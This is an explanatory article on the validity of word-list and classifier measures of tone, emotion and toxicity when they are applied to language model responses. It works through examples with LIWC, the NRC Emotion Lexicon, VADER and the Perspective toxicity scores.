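# The validity of dictionary and classifier measures of tone, emotion and toxicity in language model outputs

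## What are these measures, and what would make them valid?

Researchers often want to measure how warm, angry or abusive a language model's text sounds. Many use tools made for human writing, such as lists of emotional words or programs that detect insults in online comments. A measure is valid if its score reflects the quality it is named for, and this has to be checked again when the text was written by a machine.

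Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message calling a colleague, Dana, a worthless idiot, and the chatbot responds: "I'm sorry, but I can't write a message calling Dana a worthless idiot. I'd be happy to help you tell her, calmly, what went wrong." A human reader would probably call this response polite. But a word list that counts "sorry", "worthless", "idiot" and "wrong" as negative, and "happy" and "calmly" as positive, would find four negative words and two positive ones among 25, and rate the response as leaning negative. A toxicity classifier that learned from abusive comments might well give it a high score, because people who type "worthless idiot" in a comment are usually insulting someone.

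Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and classifiers sometimes confuse the two. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested several classifiers on expert-written replies to hate speech, which often repeat a hateful phrase in order to reject it. Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 20% of these replies on its general toxicity score. Its narrower insult score wrongly flagged only 4%, but it also missed 61% of the hateful originals. People wrote all of these texts, so the figures don't carry over directly to chatbot refusals, though classifiers plausibly make the same mistake when a refusal repeats a hateful phrase.

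The tools are either dictionaries or classifiers. A dictionary, also called a lexicon, is a list of words assigned to categories or given values, and a program scores a text by looking up its words. Psychologists mostly use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose developers used human judgment to sort words into categories such as positive emotion and negative emotion. The negative emotion category includes anxiety, anger and sadness. A classifier is a model trained on human-labelled examples to score a text for a category such as toxicity or joy. Both kinds of tool usually score one response at a time, where a response is the text a language model produces for one prompt.

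Much of the work with these scores compares models. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), an audit of chatbots in caregiving support, compared GPT, Llama and MedGemma models on six groups of LIWC categories and tested whether assigning a support role shifted every model's vocabulary by the same amount. Researchers also score a model's text before and after a change in training, to see whether the change had the intended effect. To audit a model for bias, they prompt it about different groups of people and compare the scores of its outputs. BOLD, a bias benchmark from 2021, uses ready-made classifiers. For Perspective alone, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

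These measures are popular for good reasons. Perspective, which closes at the end of December 2026, was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. No panel of readers could match that for a hundred thousand responses. Automatic scoring also spares people from reading abuse all day. With a dictionary, anyone can open the list, see which words produced a score and object to them, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. None of these advantages is evidence that the scores are right. Hartmann and colleagues think Perspective spread partly because it had already become the common point of reference.

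### From a concept to a score

Political scientists have terms for describing the problem with Dana's message. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word like "hostility". The researcher narrows this to an explicit definition, the systematized concept, which psychologists would call the construct. The third level is the instrument, the procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves.

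For the chatbot's refusal, the construct might be "hostile tone toward the user, as perceived by an adult who has read the prompt". This definition excludes an insult aimed at Dana, and a reader who knows the prompt can tell that the chatbot is repeating someone else's words. Another researcher, testing a product for small children, might prefer "presence of insulting language, quoted or not". A high score for the polite refusal would then be correct. The two researchers disagree about what to measure, and improving the classifier won't resolve that. Adcock and Collier argue that such disputes must be kept separate from disputes about whether an instrument captures an agreed definition.

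Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science, where they saw people treating the instrument as if it were the construct. In one of their examples, American healthcare programs that offered extra help to the patients with the greatest needs often chose them by predicted cost of care, which was easy to measure but was the wrong measure of need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and only 18% of the patients whom one model selected were Black.

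Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply the four levels to generative AI, using text that demeans social groups as their main example. They first choose the groups, then search the research literature for linguistic patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They define the score as the total number of these patterns in a response. They consider who or what should count the patterns only after defining the score, and the options include sociolinguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers and a classifier. They argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. The crowdworkers who label the data then rely on their own, possibly conflicting, ideas of what they are labelling.

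Researchers can easily move from one level to another without noticing. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio and video, applies six LIWC measures to summaries that the models wrote in an empathic style. It describes LIWC's Tone score as overall warmth and positivity, and concludes that the smaller models show weak "empathic performance". The word percentages are sound enough, but inferring empathy from them requires a separate argument, because a summary can show a good grasp of someone's grief in plain words, or repeat words like "support" and "together" while misunderstanding that grief.

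### Words, perceived tone and the writer's state

A phrase like "the emotion in the text" can refer to three different constructs. The first is the words the text contains, which a dictionary measures almost by definition. The second is the tone a reader perceives, which depends on word order, context, irony and the reader. The third is the state or values of whoever wrote the text.

Research on human writers shows that counts of emotion words can fail to measure what the writer feels. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) drew on four studies in which young adults reported their feelings through the day, and compared the reports with their Facebook posts. Counts of emotion words neither predicted the reported feelings nor were predicted by them. Human judges' ratings of the emotionality of the same posts did consistently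 predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

*The Language of Well-Being* looked for the same link in speech. For a week, 185 people wore an audio recorder and reported their emotions four times a day, which gave 1,579 observations. LIWC's emotion scores for their speech were not significantly associated with the emotions they reported. Neither study shows that emotion words are useless for measuring perceived tone, which is a different construct and needs its own test.

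The third construct is even harder to validate for a language model, because nobody has a trusted self-report to compare the text with. Some researchers look inside the model instead. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what it writes. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, points out that they claim only that Claude has states that function like emotions, not that it feels anything. Even for these functional states, the text is an uncertain guide. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that joy and surprise lie close together in the internal representations of the models it studied, yet the models express joy far more often. By default they also keep a professional tone that suppresses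 negative emotions. A high score for positive emotion may therefore reflect a learned style of answering, regardless of the model's internal state.

The name of a score can obscure what it measures. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) found that text from six language models often scored above 90 out of 100 on LIWC's summary score "Authentic". The paper reasonably interprets this to mean that the text sounds sincere, but a reader who sees only a column headed "Authentic" could easily take it as a finding about the models' honesty.

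### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier counted 37 different adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They recommend treating the various validation procedures as sources of evidence on the same question of whether scores support a researcher's interpretation of them. On this view, an interpretation is a claim that could be false, and evidence can support it to varying degrees. Wallach and colleagues add that the evidence is specific to a context. A tool that worked on newspaper comments needs new evidence before anyone trusts it on chatbot responses.

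Checking content is a natural first step and needs no statistics. It means asking whether the instrument leaves out something that belongs to the construct or includes something that doesn't. A dictionary of insults leaves out contempt in courteous language ("I'm sure you did your best"). Detoxify, an open classifier, includes too much if the construct is hostility. Its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so friendly swearing would count as hostile. Outsiders often notice gaps that the designers missed. In the example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might object that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational".

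A measure should also behave as established theory predicts. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, human texts about anger, fear and sadness scored near zero on LIWC's Tone, where low scores mean negative tone. This is some evidence of validity, but weak, because texts about sadness contain sad words and a measure that tracked only topic would give similar scores. A harder test would compare the scores of a cold reply and a kind reply to the same sad message.

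Agreement with other measures is harder to interpret. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, ran four safety classifiers on the same responses from five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of classifiers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Most pairs scored below 0.20. Two of the classifiers come from tests of whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A polite recipe for a poison is harmful without being rude, so these classifiers' near-zero agreement with Perspective (0.001 to 0.022) is roughly what we should expect. The low agreement between Perspective and a classifier from the ToxiGen benchmark is more worrying, because both are supposed to detect toxic language. Their kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.33.

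High agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Several such scores may correlate because they all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and so share the same error. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same comments could likewise agree about Dana's message because they learned the same error. It helps to check that a measure doesn't closely track measures of different concepts. If a toxicity score rises and falls with negative sentiment, it may be measuring that sentiment instead of toxicity.

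Wallach and colleagues also count the consequences of using a measure as evidence about its validity, which is more contentious. For example, a company that suppresses every response a tool flags as demeaning may also block help that members of a group wanted with writing about their own lives.

For perceived tone, the most direct evidence of validity is agreement with human readers of the kind of text under study. But readers' labels depend on who the readers are and what guidelines they follow. Hartmann and colleagues observe that many toxicity benchmarks use labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Agreement with those benchmarks shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. Still, there is little reason to use a measure of perceived tone that doesn't match the judgments of careful readers.

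### Counting the errors

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, an implausible change for someone with 26 years of experience. A dictionary is perfectly reliable in the simplest sense, since it always gives the same text the same score. But it also repeats its errors, so it will wrongly call the refusal about Dana negative every time. Averaging over more responses reduces random error but not consistent error, or bias. The language model is a separate source of variation, because it may write a different response each time it receives the same prompt.

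The other common statistics come from a table of counts. A classifier's score usually runs from 0 to 1, so the researcher picks a threshold, the score above which a response counts as hostile. Suppose that readers label 1,000 responses and the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Readers: hostile | Readers: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
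| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

We treat the readers' judgments as correct. Prevalence is the true share of responses that are hostile, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of hostile responses that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the remaining responses that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A higher threshold usually increases specificity and reduces sensitivity.

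Precision, the share of flagged responses that really are hostile, is only 40 of 135, or about 30%, even though those two figures sound respectable. Harmless responses are so much more common that a tenth of them outnumber four fifths of the hostile ones. A study that reported the flag rate as the rate of hostility would give 13.5% when the true rate is 5%.

Kappa measures how much the tool and the readers agree beyond what chance would produce. They agree on 895 of the 1,000 responses (89.5%), but would agree about 82.9% of the time if each assigned labels at random at the same rates. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.39.

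Precision and kappa both change with prevalence. If half of the 1,000 responses were hostile, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a precision of 89% and a kappa of 0.70. This makes the low kappas that Gugg and colleagues found harder to interpret. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether models continue them with toxic text, Perspective flagged at most 6% of any model's responses in the unmodified test. With so few positives, a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

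Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. A tool is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that of the responses it scores 0.7, readers would call about 70% toxic. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not. A chatbot's ordinary output has a very different mix, so a score of 0.7 there does not mean a 70% chance that a reader would call the response toxic.

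## How does a word list turn a response into a tone or emotion score?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about an awful week and asks whether she should still go to dinner with her sister. The chatbot responds, "That sounds like a horrible week. Dinner with your sister is a good idea, and it might even be fun." Most readers would probably find this sympathetic and mildly encouraging. Three widely used dictionary tools, LIWC-22, the NRC Emotion Lexicon and VADER, score these 20 words in quite different ways.

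### LIWC-22

LIWC-22, the 2022 version of LIWC, splits the response into words and looks up each one in its dictionary. Some dictionary entries are whole words and others are stems. A stem like "worr*" would match "worry", "worried" and "worrying". The program then divides the number of matches in each category by the total number of words. If it counts "good" and "fun" as positive and "horrible" as negative, the response is 10% positive and 5% negative. Most of the program's outputs are percentages like these. LIWC's documentation gives the example of a blog with a positive emotion score of 4.20, meaning that 4.20% of its words were positive emotion words.

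These percentages ignore how strong a word is. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, point out that "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" get the same score, because each contains one positive word.

An earlier version of LIWC had almost 4,500 words. LIWC-22 has more than 12,000 entries, including phrases and some emoticons. According to its manual, judges proposed words for each category and voted on them, and the developers then dropped words that were very rare or fitted poorly with the rest of their category. They computed the dictionary's statistics on 15,000 texts that people had written or spoken. These were of 15 kinds, including blogs, novels, tweets and transcribed conversations.

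The manual's reliability figures measure internal consistency, which is high when texts that use some of a category's words also tend to use the others. Word categories often score lower on this than questionnaires. The developers reasonably explain that a writer who has used "sad" has little reason to add "gloomy" and "tearful", while someone who has answered one question about sadness will still answer the next. Even a high figure wouldn't show that readers find texts with these words sad.

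LIWC-22 also calculates four summary variables. Tone combines positive and negative words into one score, and a score below 50 suggests a more negative tone. Analytic uses function words, such as articles and pronouns, to measure how formal and logical the language is. Clout is supposed to reflect status or confidence and is based on studies of people interacting. Authentic is based on experiments in which people were induced to be honest or deceptive, though the developers now think it mainly reflects how little people monitor what they say.

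The formulas for these variables are proprietary, although according to the documentation researchers can work them out from the published articles. In each case LIWC standardises the result and converts it to a percentile between 1 and 99, using the area under a normal curve. As a simplified example for Tone with invented numbers, suppose that positive words exceed negative words by an average of 2 percentage points in human texts, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference in the dinner response is 5 points, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. About 93% of a normal curve lies below that, so the response gets a Tone score of 93.

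Very short texts may get no summary scores. The documentation gives the example of a text containing only the word "Stop". This is sensible, but a researcher who discards responses without scores may be discarding a model's most curt ones.

### The NRC Emotion Lexicon

The NRC Emotion Lexicon (EmoLex), from the National Research Council Canada, scores each word 0 or 1 for eight emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation) and for positive and negative sentiment. The current version covers 14,182 words, according to *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* by Mohammad, its co-creator.

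In *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) paid crowdworkers four cents a word to rate words for emotion, and asked for five workers per word. The first question tested vocabulary, for example by asking which of "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain" is closest in meaning to "startle". This caught people who didn't know the word or were clicking at random, and pointed everyone to the same sense of the word. The workers then rated how strongly the word was associated with each emotion, on a four-level scale from "not" to "strongly". For the final list, Mohammad and Turney converted the two lower levels to 0 and the two higher levels to 1, and used the majority value.

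They also tested two wordings of the question. All five workers agreed 61% of the time when asked whether a word is "associated with" an emotion, and 56% of the time when asked whether it "evokes" the emotion. They speculate that "evokes" leads people to draw on their own experiences. They chose "associated", so a 1 for fear means that people connect the word with fear, not that a reader will feel afraid or that a text containing the word sounds afraid. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations*, contrasts "dejected", which denotes sadness, with "failure", which merely connotes it. Only about 9% of the terms in the 2013 study referred directly to an emotion.

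The workers often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.29 for the eight emotions and 0.54 for positive and negative sentiment. Among the emotions, agreement was highest for anger and sadness, at 0.39, and lowest for anticipation, at 0.14. Mohammad and Turney argue that kappa understates agreement here because most words have no link to most emotions, and they report that at least four of the five workers agreed in about 85% of cases. They have a point, but a finding about anticipation still has a much weaker basis than one about anger. The workers connected some terms, including "credit card" and "adjourn", with both anger and joy.

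To score a text, researchers usually count the words marked for each emotion and divide by the length of the text. Suppose the list marks "good" and "fun" for joy, and "horrible" for anger, disgust and fear. The dinner response then scores 10% for joy and 5% for each of the others. Few readers would find anger or disgust in it, because the chatbot used "horrible" to describe the user's week. The scoring method doesn't take into account what a word describes.

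Newer lists from the same group have finer values. *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2017) scores nearly 6,000 entries for four emotions by how strong the association is. The scores come from best-worst scaling, in which people pick the words with the strongest and weakest association from a small set. A 2025 list called Words of Warmth scores about 31,000 terms on qualities including warmth and trust, which may make it appealing for studying chatbots. Such lists can separate "annoyed" from "furious", but like lists of moral words, they still score words without their context.

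### VADER

Hutto and Gilbert built VADER for short social media posts, and it takes some account of context. They started with more than 9,000 words, slang terms, acronyms and emoticons, and asked ten people to rate each from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 whose average rating wasn't zero and on which the raters didn't differ too widely. A word's average rating is its valence, which is 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible". In a notebook on nbviewer, "love" has eight ratings of 3 and two of 4, which gives it a valence of 3.2.

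VADER adjusts these valences with a few rules, which Hutto and Gilbert derived from a close reading of 800 tweets. They then ran an experiment to find out how much some of the features matter. Thirty people rated versions of the same tweets with different punctuation, capitals or degree words, and one exclamation mark made the ratings about 0.29 points more extreme. Many researchers use the version of VADER in the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a library for the programming language Python. Its rules appear in Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

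| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | Each makes the total 0.292 more extreme, up to four marks |
| A sentiment word in capitals, among words that aren't | The word becomes 0.733 more extreme |
| Degree words, such as "very" or "slightly" | The word becomes up to 0.293 more or less extreme |
| A negation among the three preceding words | Multiplies the word's valence by −0.74 |
| "But" | Halves the valences before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 |

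VADER then adds up the adjusted valences. If the sum is x, the "compound" score is x / √(x² + 15), which lies between −1 and 1.

None of the rules applies to the dinner response. Its sentiment words are "horrible" (−2.5), "good" (1.9), "fun" (2.3) and "like" (1.5). The values for "like" and "fun" appear in a worked example on coderapp. The sum is 3.2, so the compound score is 3.2 / √25.24, or about 0.64. "Like" adds 1.5 points even though the chatbot used it only for a comparison, in "sounds like". Without those points, the score would be 0.40.

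Researchers often convert the compound score into a label. Hutto and Gilbert counted texts above 0.05 as positive and texts below −0.05 as negative, whereas VADER's *About the Scoring* lists 0.5 and −0.5 as typical thresholds. A response whose only sentiment word is "good" scores 0.44, which is positive by the first rule and neutral by the second.

### Long and short responses

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on tweets and on single sentences from reviews and newspaper opinion pieces. Chatbots often write hundreds of words, and the compound score behaves badly at that length because it depends on a sum. Imagine a short response in which the valences add up to 4, and another that is ten times as long but has the same tone in every sentence. Now imagine a second model whose tone is twice as positive:

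| | Short response | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| First model | x = 4, score 0.72 | x = 40, score 0.995 |
| Second model, twice as positive | x = 8, score 0.90 | x = 80, score 0.999 |

The first model's score rises from 0.72 to 0.995 although only the length has changed, and the difference between the two models falls from 0.18 to 0.004 in the long responses. This crowding at the end of a scale is called saturation. Because of it, a long, mildly pleasant explanation of tax law can score higher than "Great, love it!", which gets 0.86. A long text with slightly more negative than positive words can score close to −1. An average over many long responses then mostly reflects how many scored above or below zero, rather than how positive or negative they were.

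One remedy is to score each sentence and take the average. VADER's instructions, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, recommend splitting longer texts into sentences. The choice matters even for the two-sentence dinner response. Its first sentence scores −0.25 and its second 0.74, for an average of 0.24, far below the 0.64 for the whole text. A study that reports VADER scores therefore needs to state which unit of text it scored.

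Splitting the text also avoids two quirks in the NLTK code. The program applies the "but" rule only to the first "but" and extends it to the end of the text. If a 500-word response has "but" in its first sentence, every later sentiment word counts one and a half times. For a repeated word, the program always uses the context of the first occurrence. In "This isn't a good idea. A good walk or a good book might work," the negation applies only to the first "good", but the program reverses all three.

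VADER also returns the proportions of a text that are positive, negative and neutral, which don't saturate as the text gets longer. In VADER's *Python Code Example*, "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny" is rated 74.6% positive, and the negated version, "VADER is not smart, handsome, nor funny", is rated 64.6% negative.

LIWC's percentages don't saturate with length either, since ten times as much text with the same mix of words gives the same percentage. But they are noisy in short texts. In a 20-word response, each word is worth 5 percentage points. If 5% of a model's words were positive and each word were drawn independently, about 36% of its 20-word responses would contain no positive words, and the standard deviation of the percentage between responses would be almost 5 points. For 500-word responses, it would be about 1 point. In real text, emotional words tend to occur together rather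 than independently, so the true noise is probably greater.

The summary variables can magnify this noise. If the chatbot had left out "and it might even be fun", the response would have one positive and one negative word, and its Tone on the invented scale above would fall from 93 to 16. A reader would hardly notice any difference in tone. Researchers can reduce the noise by pooling many responses before calculating the percentages, but they then lose the score for each response.

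### Typical errors

Some errors come from negation. A plain word count ignores the "not" in "You are not a failure" and counts "failure". VADER's negation rule works for "This isn't a good idea", which scores −0.34, but misses "I don't think that this is a good idea", which scores 0.44 because "don't" is too far from "good". Chatbots often phrase objections politely, which tends to put more words between the negation and the word it negates.

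The NLTK list of negations also lacks the word "no", so "good" keeps its positive value in "There is no good evidence for this". The code recognises contractions only with a straight apostrophe. If a model writes "isn’t" with a curly one, the program misses the negation and scores "This isn’t a good idea" as positive. Two models could therefore get different scores for the same sentence because they use different apostrophes. Converting curly apostrophes to straight ones before scoring fixes this.

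Words with several senses are a problem for every word list. Mohammad and Turney give the example of "shout", which suggests anger in a scolding but not in "Give me a shout if you need any help", a sentence a chatbot might write. They collected ratings for separate senses to deal with this. However, *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) explains that the word-level version of EmoLex gives each word the emotions of all its senses combined. A researcher who uses it counts the angry sense of a word even when the text uses the friendly one.

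Other words have their usual meaning but describe the topic rather than the tone. "The biopsy was negative, so there is no sign of cancer" is good news, but a dictionary that lists "negative" and "cancer" as negative words would count two negative words and no positive ones. TStat's *What Is Sentiment Analysis?* reports that Loughran and McDonald found in 2011 that about three quarters of the negative words in a general dictionary were typically not negative in finance. "Cancer" was one of their examples, because in company reports it often identifies an industry. For the same reason, a chatbot that answers medical questions may score as sadder or more fearful than one that answers questions about cooking. Giving both models the same questions helps, but a model that explains a disease in detail will still use more medical words than one that tells the user to see a doctor.

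Quotation adds words that the model isn't using to express its own attitude, as in the refusal about Dana. This also happens in ordinary editing. If a chatbot explains that it replaced "I hate this job" with "This role no longer suits me", a dictionary still counts the word "hate", even though the chatbot removed it from the edited text.

Chatbots also repeat many polite phrases. "Great question!" adds at least 3.1 to VADER's sum, more than "horrible" subtracts. Apologies and sympathy lower the score. Suppose two chatbots respond to someone whose dog has died. One writes: "That sounds horrible. I'm so sorry you're hurting." The other writes: "Okay. Is there a good reason you're telling me?" Most dictionaries would count the first response as negative. In the second, VADER finds only the positive words "okay" and "good". Ranking the second response as more positive would be correct for a study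 of which emotions the words mention, but it is backwards for a study of warmth.

Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective*, link such problems to a tension between the reliability of automatic counts and their validity. They write that LIWC is supposed to analyse the form and function of language at the same time, whereas people who analyse a text by hand can consider how a phrase functions in context.

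Mohammad and Turney suggest averaging over many words to make up for unreliable entries. This may help with unusual word senses in a varied collection of texts, but not with phrases that a model repeats. If one model begins every refusal with "I'm sorry" and another with "I'd be happy to help with something else", their scores will differ misleadingly, and more data will only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

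### Percentiles outside the human range

LIWC's summary variables can also be poor at distinguishing between texts written by models. In an invented example of the Tone scale, a text in which positive words exceed negative words by 2 percentage points scores 50, a difference of 4 points scores 84, and differences of 7 and 10 points both score 99, the maximum. The scale separates texts well within the range common in human writing, but hardly at all beyond it. If training has made several chatbots more cheerful than almost any human writer, they may all score close to 99 despite large differences in how many positive words they use.

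The normal curve is also only an approximation. Many short human texts contain no emotional words, so the real distribution of scores may have a very different shape. A Tone of 93 means that 93% of the theoretical curve lies below that score, but the percentage of actual texts below it may differ.

Even a score in the middle of the scale may lose its meaning when the text comes from a language model. The word patterns behind Clout and Authentic were informative because they correlated with other characteristics of the people studied. For example, people of higher status tended to say "you" and "we" more often and "I" less often. A chatbot giving instructions often says "you" because it is addressing a user, and it has no position in a hierarchy. According to LIWC's documentation, prepared speeches tend to score low on Authentic, and spontaneous conversations between close friends tend to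 score high. The models with very high Authentic scores in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* had learned the word patterns of unguarded speech, but nobody has shown that these patterns indicate a lack of self-monitoring in a language model.

The original percentages are easier to interpret. "9% of model A's words were positive, compared with 6% of model B's" still accurately describes the words even when both figures are far above the human average. Researchers who want a human baseline can ask people to respond to the same prompts and count their words in the same way, which gives a more relevant comparison than a mixture of novels and tweets.

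## Do tone and emotion scores agree with what readers perceive?

Most evidence on how well tone scores match readers' judgments comes from human writing, especially news. In these studies, scores for single texts depend heavily on the tool used, though averages over many texts can follow human labels closely.

### Single texts

Communication researchers have often tested dictionaries on economic news. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) used Dutch headlines to compare manual annotation, crowdworkers, dictionaries and machine learning. *What's the Tone?* tested five off-the-shelf sentiment tools and two tailor-made dictionaries against hand-coded articles. The off-the-shelf tools overlapped little with one another, so they can't all have matched the human coders well. The tools agreed with the human codes no better on headlines than on full articles, even though full articles quote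 several people and change topic.

This disagreement lets researchers try several dictionaries and report whichever gives the most convenient answer. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) calculated 37 dictionary-based sentiment scores for the same collection of news, related each to US presidential approval, and found that the statistical significance of the relationship varied with the score. They advise against testing one hypothesis with several dictionaries, and recommend checking whether the length of a text affects its score. Both recommendations apply equally to comparisons of chatbots.

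Classifiers trained on human labels tend to do better than dictionaries. *Automated Text Classification of News Articles* (2021) found that they did so on several criteria. It also found that researchers with a fixed number of labels should use them to cover more articles rather than to have more coders label each article.

### What averaging can repair

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that researchers rarely need the score of a single text. Many study emotion arcs, which show how emotion rises and falls across a series of texts. To draw an arc, they order the texts by time and take a moving average of the scores over a window of, say, 100 texts. According to *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), Teodorescu and Mohammad showed in 2023 that arcs from dictionary scores can reproduce arcs from human labels with an accuracy of 0.9 or more if the window covers at least 100 texts.

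Averaging works because random errors cancel out. Suppose that readers would give two chatbots the same average tone, 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. A dictionary's score for a single response is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.40. It also scores chatbot A's responses 0.05 too low on average, because A apologises a lot. The random error in an average of n independent responses is 0.40 / √n, but the systematic error doesn't depend on n:

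| Responses per chatbot | Random error in each average | Systematic error in A's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The false difference between the chatbots would probably go unnoticed with 100 responses each, but with 10,000 each it would be almost nine times its standard error and statistically significant on any test.

An arc for a single speaker avoids much of this problem, because if the dictionary makes the same error throughout, the whole arc moves up or down but keeps its shape. Two chatbots phrase things differently, so the dictionary may make different errors on each, which can distort a comparison between them.

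The number of words scored at a time matters too. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared real therapy sessions with ones written by language models, using a word list with ratings for valence (how positive a word is), arousal and dominance. The study scored only ten words at a time and found more emotional variability in the real sessions, most clearly for arousal. But word-list scores for such short stretches vary a lot by chance, which must account for part of the measured variability. The averages for whole sessions, which suggest that the synthetic counsellors used more positive language than the real ones, are less affected by chance because they are based on far more text.

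### How emotion classifiers work

Researchers usually build an emotion classifier from a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language. They train it on thousands of human-written posts that people have labelled with emotions, until it assigns high probabilities to those labels. A popular training set, GoEmotions, consists of 58,009 Reddit comments that crowdworkers labelled using 27 emotion categories.

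Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, criticise such datasets for their short texts, limited labels and reliance on outsiders to judge what an author felt. They built an alternative from Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, using 251 different emotion words. Their objection to outside labels makes sense if the aim is to recover the author's feelings, but not if it is to measure the tone readers perceive.

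The short texts are a bigger problem for anyone studying chatbots, because GoEmotions comments average 13 words and a chatbot may write several hundred. Some classifiers cannot process that much text. The one in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, which scored tweets, accepted at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it would leave most of a long response unscored.

Classifiers can also misdescribe tone when their fixed set of labels lacks a suitable one. Many use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Suppose a chatbot tells someone whose dog has died, "I'm so sorry. You gave him a wonderful life." Most readers would call this kind or compassionate, but these classifiers would have to label it as something else, such as sadness, joy or perhaps "neutral".

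Many classifiers also require the probabilities of all labels to add up to 1, so a higher score for one label lowers the probabilities of the others. The network calculates a raw score z for each label and converts it to a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all labels. For example, with seven labels, a text with a raw score of 3 for anger and 0 for everything else has a 0.77 probability of anger. If a second text scores 3 for both anger and disgust and 0 for the rest, its probability of anger is only 0.44, though a reader might find both texts equally angry. Other classifiers score each label separately, which avoids this problem.

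The mix of training examples also matters. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) sorted GoEmotions comments into Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, which gave them 19,440 comments for joy and 814 for fear. With about 24 joyful comments for every fearful one, a classifier trained on this data would probably tend to label doubtful cases as joy.

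### A test with readers of model text

Diallo and colleagues used the comments to steer a small Llama 3 model, which means changing its internal activations while it writes. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on comments with that label and subtracted the average for the other labels. They added the difference to the model's activations as it responded to 19 prompts, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

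This gave 48 texts per prompt, though the six unsteered ones were identical. Ten people rated all the texts for a given prompt, 190 people in total. They rated each emotion from 0 to 7 and were told to rate the emotion in the text rather than their own feelings. An emotion classifier scored the same texts. It was 66% accurate on a balanced test set of six emotions. The paper puts chance at about 14%, which would fit seven labels better than six.

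| Steered towards | Readers' average rating, unsteered | Readers' average rating, full strength | Correlation between readers and classifier | Reliability of a single reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 | 0.24 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.42 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 | 0.05 |

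The correlations between the classifier's scores and the ratings of emotional intensity average 0.776, though the paper's abstract describes this as agreement about "quality". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation is based on only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength, and stronger steering raised most of the ratings and scores together. Quantities that rise together tend to correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 8 have a correlation of 0.98 with their own squares. The results show that the classifier can usually detect stronger steering in the average of many texts, but not that it can tell which of two ordinary responses sounds sadder.

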